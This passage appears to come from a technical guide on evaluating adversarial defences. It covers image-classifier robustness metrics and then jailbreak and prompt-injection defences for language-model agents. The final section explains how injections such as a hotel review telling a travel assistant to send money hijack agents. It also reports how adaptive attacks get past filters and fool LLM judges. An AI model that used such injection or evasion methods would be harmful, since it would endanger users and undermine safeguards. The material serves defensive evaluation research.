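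The attacker may also be able to train more copies of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied a Google classifier that identifies file types. Adversarial examples made on one copy fooled a separately retrained copy 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. Most of this gap disappeared when the attacker trained several copies and looked for examples that fooled all of them, so retraining gave much less protection against this attacker.

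Noise defences take even less compute to copy, because an attacker who knows the original weights and the noise distribution can make as many copies as necessary without any training. To test installation robustness, evaluators should therefore build adversarial examples on several copies, score them on new ones, and keep adding copies until R stops rising.

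## Comparing defences when the scores conflict

The defence with the highest robust accuracy often makes more mistakes on ordinary images than other defences, or takes longer to run. Anyone choosing between defences has to measure these drawbacks before weighing them against the gain in robustness. The measured loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on which undefended model the tester uses as the baseline.

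### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a model's clean accuracy with that of earlier defended models. Bunzel points out that this hides the cost, because a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence gave up two points or ten. VanillaBench, Bunzel's benchmark from July 2026, therefore calculates

accuracy gap = (clean accuracy of the defended model) − (clean accuracy of an undefended model)

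for 186 defended models from four RobustBench rankings. It uses several undefended reference points, mostly from the public leaderboards of Papers with Code. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a harder relative of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

| Ranking | Models | Gap to best model | Gap to median model | Gap to best model of the same year | Gap to same architecture |
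|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 |

On ImageNet, the best undefended model reached 91.0% accuracy, 17.9 points above the defended average of 73.1%. The gap shrinks to 8.5 points when each defended network is compared with an undefended one of the same architecture. The rest of the gap comes mainly from differences between the networks and their training. Even 8.5 points is a lot, because the defended networks mislabel about 27% of photographs and their undefended counterparts about 18%, which means nearly 50% more mistakes.

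The median is a poor reference point because it depends on which models people happened to submit. The 105 undefended ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that learned from only one or a few examples per class.

The same-architecture figures are approximate too. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published result for the exact network and used the result for a related network. For example, Bunzel used WideResNet-40-8 in place of the larger WideResNet-70-16. One defended WideResNet-70-16 therefore appears to score 0.17 points higher on clean images than its undefended counterpart, but an undefended network of the same size might score higher still. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while both CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly. Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, but many of the undefended scores come from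 the networks' original training recipes. Newer recipes would probably raise those scores and widen the gap.

To show how much a defence reduces clean accuracy, its designer should compare the defended model with the same network trained on the same data, with equal care, but without the defence. The two versions of Swin-L described earlier come close to this, with 86.13% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 78.53% after adversarial training, a drop of 7.6 points. A company deciding whether to adopt a defence should instead compare the defended model with the one it would otherwise deploy. If its current classifier scores 88%, switching to the defended Swin-L would lower clean accuracy by more than nine points, whatever architecture the current classifier uses.

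Averages also hide large differences between defences. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap to the best undefended model ranged from 4.3 to 54.8 points. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest gap.

### Training cost and running cost

Adversarial training makes a model more expensive to train but no slower to use, while purification adds work to every classification. The time ratio defined earlier measures the cost of running a defence. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025), which concerns a defence for private training data, adds a matching ratio for the cost of training:

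training overhead = (training cost with the defence) / (training cost without it)

Training compute here includes every part of the deployed system, such as a separate detector, but not models trained only for comparison. A purifier that needs a new diffusion model therefore requires training compute even if the classifier stays the same.

A slowdown ratio can mislead if the times aren't reported with it. A denoiser that takes 50 milliseconds makes a 5-millisecond classifier take 11 times as long, but only doubles the time of a 50-millisecond classifier. The baseline also has to be efficient. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), robust training on one small dataset took 0.66 milliseconds and standard training took 0.74, probably because the researchers had optimised the standard code less. At inference, their slowest defence raised the time from 0.65 to 3.47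 milliseconds. They recommend doing the extra computation during training when users need fast answers or the inputs are large.

The number of images a system will process also matters. Suppose adversarial training needs 480 extra GPU-hours, while a ready-made purifier needs no training but adds 0.39 seconds to each image. The purifier will have used more computation than the extra training after about 4.4 million images. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80–90% of machine-learning computation goes into using models, not training them.

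They also warn against claims that a method does almost as well as a rival with far less training, because the rival's designers may never have tried to shorten its training. A defence that reaches 56% robust accuracy in a quarter of the time taken by a 58% rival has an advantage only if the rival scores below 56% on the same short schedule.

### How to measure time and memory

Researchers often report the number of arithmetic operations or weights because these don't depend on the hardware. Neither reliably predicts speed. *Vision Transformers in 2022* (2022) compared four image classifiers:

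| Network | Weights | Operations per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S/36 | 68 million | 48.0 billion | 24.0 |
| DeiT-B/16-D | 87 million | 55.5 billion | 83.1 |
| Swin-L/4 | 196 million | 103.9 billion | 36.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 190.7 billion | 31.5 |

CaiT has the fewest weights and operations but is the slowest. It has 36 layers, and a processor has to finish each layer before starting the next. Moving data in and out of memory also takes time that an operation count doesn't include.

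Speed can mean latency, which is how long one input or batch takes, or throughput, which is how many images the system handles per second. In an example from Dehghani and colleagues, a system that processes a batch of 100 images in one second has a throughput of 100 images per second and a latency of one second. Dividing the time by the batch size gives 10 milliseconds per image, but a user still waits one second. The report should therefore give the latency for a single image and the throughput for a stated larger batch.

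To time a defence, a tester can:

1. Keep the software, numerical precision and image size the same for both models, as well as the hardware and batch size.
2. Run a few batches first and discard their times, because the first runs include one-off setup.
3. Time the complete system, from the incoming image to the label, and wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock.
4. Repeat this many times, and report the slowest 5% along with the median time and peak memory.

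The third step prevents a common distortion. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that the purifier DiffPure takes 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per ImageNet photograph, depending on its noise setting, and uses about 7 GB of memory. It lists its own defence at 0.4 milliseconds and 0.03 GB, which would make it at least 14,000 times faster. But the ResNet-50 classifier in this test has about 26 million weights, which normally take up 0.1 GB, so the 0.03 GB almost certainly leaves out the classifier, and the 0.4 milliseconds probably does too. If the classifier takes 5 milliseconds, the complete system is about 1,000 times faster than DiffPure at its fastest setting, which is still a huge advantage but much smaller than 14,000 times.

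Settings can matter as much as the choice of defence. In *NADD*, the purifier's running time rises from 1.2 to 24.7 seconds per ImageNet image as the diffusion time step rises from 10 to 200. A fair comparison therefore uses the same setting to measure both robust accuracy and running time. It also uses the same image size for each defence. The defence in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) enlarges CIFAR-10 images before cleaning them, so the paper compares its speed with a diffusion purifier's on ImageNet, where both work at the same size. The paper's defence took 14.10 seconds per image, and the diffusion purifier took 5.11.

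Some defences take longer on some images than on others. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added early exits to a network, so that it can stop as soon as its confidence in a label is high enough. On MNIST this cut the number of operations by 34% with no loss of clean or robust accuracy. But that figure is an average over the test set, and an attacker might be able to create images that use the whole network. Testers should time such a defence on images designed to slow it down.

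Reports of training time should also name the machine used. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that one adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 took 1 hour 22 minutes, plus or minus about four minutes, on a single GH200 processor. Other defences in the paper were trained on different processors, and the paper does not compare the training times.

### DEEPSEC: many scores, wrong attacks

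Adding more scores doesn't help if the security scores are wrong. In *DEEPSEC* (2019), Ling, Ji and colleagues reimplemented many published attacks and defences on a platform that scored the defences on security and on how well they preserved a model's ordinary performance. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that most of these defences had no robustness against the best known attacks. The main fault was that Ling and colleagues had built their adversarial examples on undefended models and reused them on the defended ones. The same fault later undermined the VGG19 study.

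DEEPSEC averaged each defence's results over attacks, which can rank a useless defence above a better one. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy under nine weak attacks and 0% under a strong one, while another keeps 50% under all ten. The first averages 81% and the second 50%, although the strong attack defeats the first completely. DEEPSEC's averages favoured a weak form of adversarial training over Mądry and colleagues' version, which earlier tests had found to be stronger.

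The averages also mixed threat models. Using them amounted to assuming an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then a random attack that uses it. Carlini observed that no real attacker would do this.

Several of DEEPSEC's attacks and at least one of its defences had faulty code. Its version of FGSM fooled a digit classifier on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same model on 66%. Its version of Mądry and colleagues' defence used a small network and 20 passes through the data instead of 83. In one set of results, attacks did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, another sign that they were faulty.

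DEEPSEC also reported its scores without margins of error. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same attack can differ by 15 points.

Another table made LLC, a one-step attack that aims for the least likely label, look stronger than ILLC, its repeated version. It listed success rates of 38.8% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC against an adversarially trained model. But it counted only images that had already fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on about 163.

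### The designers' reply

Carlini also raised these points on the project's public code page, where DEEPSEC's designers replied. In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), they agreed that security concerns the worst case but defended a "statistical or practical" view. They wrote that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is secure against every attack. They added that Mądry and colleagues' model is stronger only within its perturbation budget.

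Carlini accepted that security comes in degrees, but replied that worst-case accuracy can measure them. For example, on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, Mądry and colleagues' model kept about 45% accuracy and the purifier PixelDefend kept 9%. An average over attacks could be meaningful in practice if each attack were weighted by how often real attackers use it and attackers could not switch to another. DEEPSEC's weights reflected only which attacks the platform included. Its designers were right about the perturbation budget, but their point is a reason to score each threat model separately.

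In a second discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the designers pointed out that their paper openly assumed an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They also argued that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove one is the best. This is true, but replaying old adversarial examples usually gives a much higher upper bound on a defence's robustness than an adaptive attack does. Carlini asked them to write "transfer-only attacks" wherever they stated a conclusion, because a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attackers.

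In *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (2019), the designers answered the point about LLC and ILLC by saying that the table measured defences, not attacks, and that another table compared the attacks correctly. Carlini agreed with this reading but expected people to misread the table anyway. Printing the number of images beside each percentage would have prevented the mistake.

### Three ways to combine scores

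Suppose a tester has measured four defences for the same network on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly under every attack tried, including adaptive attacks, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86% | 0% | 10 ms |
| Defence A | 78% | 58% | 10 ms |
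| Defence B | 84% | 45% | 10 ms |
| Defence C | 78% | 59% | 400 ms |
| Defence D | 76% | 44% | 12 ms |

The safest first step is to remove any defence that another one matches or beats on every score and beats on at least one. Defence A beats D on all three scores, so D goes. The remaining defences form the Pareto frontier. This step doesn't require deciding how much each score matters, but it can't choose between the defences that remain. It also keeps C because of a one-point lead, or 50 images. If a paired comparison shows that this lead could be chance, there is little reason to keep C. Adding more scores makes the method less useful, because almost every defence is then best at something.

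Thresholds can narrow the list further. A photo-sorting service might require at least 80% clean accuracy and at most 50 milliseconds per image, which leaves B and the undefended model. A service that faces frequent attacks might require at least 55% robust accuracy with the same time limit, which leaves only A. Thresholds suit real limits, such as the memory of a phone. They work badly when the limit is arbitrary, since a defence with 79.9% clean accuracy fails and one with 80.0% passes. The buyer should set thresholds before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily pick ones that favour a preferred defence.

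A weighted sum turns several scores into one, and the result depends on the weights. With equal weights for clean and robust accuracy, A scores 68 and B scores 64.5. With 80% of the weight on clean accuracy and 20% on robust accuracy, A scores 74 and B scores 76.2.

Rescaling the scores before adding them, so that the worst model in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1, also makes the comparison between two defences depend on which others are in the group. With only A and B, each gets one 0 and one 1, so they tie. If a useless defence with 78% clean and 10% robust accuracy is added, B's rescaled robustness rises from 0 to 0.73, and B wins by 1.73 to 1.

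Bunzel doesn't merge clean and robust accuracy into one number, because any such number loses information. The Defense Optimality Index in *Adversarial Frontiers* doesn't require choosing a single perturbation budget, but it leaves out running time. A weighted sum is most useful when the weights represent something a buyer can estimate.

### Weighting by how often attacks occur

One such quantity is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, p. The expected share of correct answers is

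expected accuracy = (1 − p) · (clean accuracy) + p · (robust accuracy)

If a fraction p of inputs is attacked, A answers 78 − 20p per cent of them all correctly and B answers 84 − 39p per cent. The two are equal when 19p = 6, so B gives more correct answers until about 32% of inputs are attacked.

| Share attacked | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
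| 2% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| 10% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 80.1% | 76.1% |
| 50% | 43.0% | 68.0% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The undefended model does best until about 4% of inputs are attacked. A comparison that left it out would miss this.

The crossing point between A and B is sensitive to the strength of the attacks. If a stronger attack lowered A's robust accuracy from 58% to 50% and left B's at 45%, B would be ahead until about 55% of inputs were attacked. p can also change after deployment, because attackers may target a service more often once they learn that it is easy to fool.

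C classifies more images correctly than A whenever there are attacks, but it needs a lot of extra computation to do so. Suppose a service processes a million images a day and attackers alter 1% of them. C then gives about 100 more correct answers a day than A and uses about 108 more GPU-hours, which is more than one GPU-hour for each extra correct answer.

### When one failure is very costly

Expected accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Mislabelling a holiday photograph is a nuisance, while letting a thief unlock a bank account can cost thousands of pounds. If an ordinary mistake costs 1 unit and a successful attack costs K units, the expected cost per image is

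(1 − p) · (1 − clean accuracy) + p · (1 − robust accuracy) · K

With 1% of inputs attacked, the expected loss is 0.218 + 0.0042K for A and 0.158 + 0.0055K for B, where K is how many times worse a successful attack is than an ordinary mistake. A has the lower expected loss once K exceeds about 46, even though B is clearly better on expected accuracy alone.

Even expected cost is the wrong measure if a single successful attack would be a disaster. An attacker who can try ten different images, each with the average chance of success, has a probability of 1 − 0.58¹⁰, or 99.6%, of fooling A at least once, and 99.97% for B. A white-box attacker can do better by testing images on a private copy and submitting only one that works. Neither defence is good enough here, and the difference between 58% and 45% hardly matters. The owner needs another safeguard, such as a second form of identification,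 or should not let the classifier make the decision alone.

### A one-page reporting template

The entries below describe defence A and are invented. A designer can replace them with their own and put the completed table near the start of a paper.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 55% robust accuracy on ImageNet, for any wrong label |
| Attacker | Knows the code, weights and training method |
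| Permitted change | ℓ∞, 4/255, applied after resizing and before normalisation |
| Test images | RobustBench's 5,000 images, 224 × 224 pixels |
| Undefended baseline | Same network, data and training length: 86% clean, 0% robust |
| Clean accuracy | 78% ± 1.1 points; gap of −8 points |
| Robust accuracy | 58% ± 1.4 points, per-image worst case over all attacks |
| Each attack alone | AutoAttack 61%; adaptive attack 59%, with steps, restarts and loss |
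| Other budgets | Robustness curve from 0 to 16/255 |
| Certified accuracy | None |
| Randomness | None; otherwise the number of tries and the scoring rule |
| Checks on the attack | Finds 99% of planted examples; doubling the steps changes nothing; 0% accuracy at 128/255 |
| Who attacked it | The designers, for 60 hours; no outside test yet |
| Training | 640 GPU-hours, against 160 for the baseline, on a named GPU |
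| Time per image | 10 ms at batch size 1, with and without the defence |
| Throughput | 900 images per second at batch size 128, with and without the defence |
| Peak memory | 1.5 GB at batch size 1, with and without the defence |
| Measurement setup | GPU model, software versions and numerical precision |
| Released files | Code, weights, altered images and the result for each image |
| Known weaknesses | Not tested against stickers, rotation or blur |

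## Applying the standards to language-model defences

Developers of large language models try to stop two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, someone might write a hotel review that includes an instruction for a travel assistant to send money to a stranger. Injections matter most for agents, which can send emails, make payments and delete files.

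The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which the attack works. As with images, a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed, so the measured rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

### What changes when the input is text

Most of the earlier advice still applies, including stating the threat model, testing against an attacker who knows the defence, and reporting a worst-case score for each scenario.

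The perturbation budget does not carry over from image classifiers to language models. Rando and colleagues point out that image tests limit the change because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a panda with a cat, the classifier's label changes, but the classifier is still correct. A jailbreak defence should block weapon instructions whatever the user typed, so the attacker does not have to stay close to an original text and may write anything, at any length, over several turns.

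The number of attempts can serve as a budget instead. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios were probably much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A report should therefore give results for each setting and plot success against the number of attempts, like a robustness curve.

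Deciding whether an attack worked is also harder. A wrong image label is easy to check, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with such judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker. An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model. And a defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same harmful replies. Testers can reduce these errors by using a judge unrelated to the defence and reading a sample of the replies themselves.

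Finally, attackers of language models have no reliable equivalent of PGD. An attacker can raise a colour value slightly but can't move a word part of the way towards another, so gradients are much less useful. People are often better than programs at finding attacks.

### Twelve defences re-tested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They adapted an attack to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers, whereas many evaluations in this field reuse a fixed list of old attacks.

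Most of the prompt-injection defences were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where a program can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The table gives results for agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive attack is the automated search, limited to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | What it does | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
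|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
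| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Successful searches needed a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. PIGuard was the most robust, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, which adds protective wording to the prompt, and in every case tested against StruQ, Data Sentinel and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model.

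A static test can also make a defence look effective when the undefended model already resists the attack. The static attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so its success rate was also 0% against all seven defences in the table. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker, as expected from Kerckhoffs' principle. On another model, Llama-3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% of the time with a full description.

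### What human testers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result supports using both methods, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats a program.

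The contest also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of robustness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded when Spotlighting was used and 28.8% succeeded when it wasn't. Differences in the attackers' skill and practice may explain this gap, rather than Spotlighting making the model weaker. Whether any attacker succeeded is a better test of worst-case robustness.

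Nasr and colleagues used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank all twelve. They also left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan.

### AutoDojo and the defences that limit actions

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including this kind, on five models, mainly with 389 combinations of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. A language model wrote each injection and revised it over six rounds. The only feedback it received was how often each version had worked, and it had no information about which defence was in use.

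Four of the ten defences limit what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text:

- Progent derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and updates it as the agent works.
- DRIFT, unrelated to the image defence of that name, plans a sequence of actions and checks departures from it.
- CaMeL turns the request into a program, and a separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text.
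- ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive value, such as the account to pay, came from untrusted text.

These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt wording | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
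| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text, even when an existing injection worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so the fair attack success rate is at least the higher of the two.

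The defences that limit actions resisted attacks best, and none had an attack success rate above 9% on any of the five models. CaMeL was the most secure, but its agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports a larger loss in three simulated workplaces, where CaMeL completed only 6% to 23% of ordinary tasks, compared with at least 92% without a defence. Attack success against CaMeL there was 0.6% to 2.2%.

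ROPE had the best balance of security and usefulness, but four of AutoDojo's authors also designed ROPE, so it needs an independent test. Progent's loss of usefulness was small on some tasks but large on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. It completed 6.7% of them, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent and 43.3% for ROPE.

Vague requests were also riskier. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user specified the action and its details, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the text, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases based on four user tasks. A test should still include such requests.

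AutoDojo's attacker was fairly weak. It beat PIGuard in 28% of cases, while the attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 49% to 71% of cases on other models and scenarios. Their attack could see the filter's scores and make up to 800 queries. The low attack success rates against Progent and DRIFT may therefore make those defences look stronger than they are, particularly because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a cheaper version of each defence than the one they scored. There is better reason to expect CaMeL and ROPE to hold up, since rewording an injection doesn't change where a value came from. Their protection still depends on correct rules about which sources to trust.

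Designers who can't run a strong adaptive attack should narrow their claim. For example, *RAISED* (2026) tried an automated adaptive attack on its defence, but the attack never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper did not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness, and claimed protection only against static attacks.

### Usefulness, refusals and cost

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a test of a jailbreak defence needs to measure how often the system blocks harmless requests as well as how often attacks succeed. A test of a prompt-injection defence needs to measure the share of ordinary tasks the system completes, along with attack success. Both tests need to measure how much computation the defence adds.

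Stronger protection can cause more wrongful refusals for each attack it stops. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a simple reminder in the prompt reduced attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each percentage point of wrongful refusals, while the layered defence reduced it by only 2.9 points.

Anthropic has published all three kinds of figure for its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Paid testers looked for ways to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail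 an unguarded model would give. Language models graded the answers.

| System | Computing cost, previous system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
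| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* first runs a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The version in the third row refused less traffic than the final system. These two form the Pareto frontier, because the third-row version beats both of the others on cost, refusals and vulnerabilities per query. The final system's refusal figure comes from a month-long trial on real traffic and includes every query the system flagged, so some of those refusals may have been justified.

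The security gain is less certain than the savings. At the previous system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the testers' questions and payments changed between rounds.

Whether testers find an attack also depends on who they are. In the paid programme, nobody found one method that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions against the third-row version. Expert testers outside the programme found such methods, with considerable effort and automated tools.

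The balance between catching harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones can change with each new model. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than before, accepting more wrongful refusals to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful requests.

### Can anyone measure progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. Research on image attacks at least has a clear goal, a fixed budget and an exact score, while language-model research often lacks all three. Companies also update their models without notice, so others may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues recommend studying smaller, precisely defined problems, but accept that demonstrations of real weaknesses are useful even when "harm" has no exact definition.

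They also consider several objections. One is that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one, and that researchers could still invent toy versions for text, such as attacks of a fixed length. Another is that stopping jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but distinguish this from security in the worst case.

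Their argument is strongest for jailbreaks, where success depends on a judgement about harm. It is weaker for prompt injections, as they partly acknowledge, because a program can often check whether the agent took a forbidden action. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built such a test, with 100 scenarios, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Each attack tries to make the agent take one particular action unrelated to the user's request, and a fixed rule compares the result with that action, so no judge is needed. Most of the actions are harmless, so a model can't pass just by recognising danger.

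The test also fixes the number of queries, so the models can be compared. The table shows how many scenarios each model withstood against the strongest attacker, a team of agents running Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the Gemini models' external defences.

| Model under attack | Withstood 150 queries | Withstood up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
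| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, so researchers can measure progress on a well-defined injection problem. But the scores depend heavily on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 100 scenarios for 150 queries when the attackers were agents running any of three weaker Gemini models. A tester with only those attackers would have reported perfect robustness.
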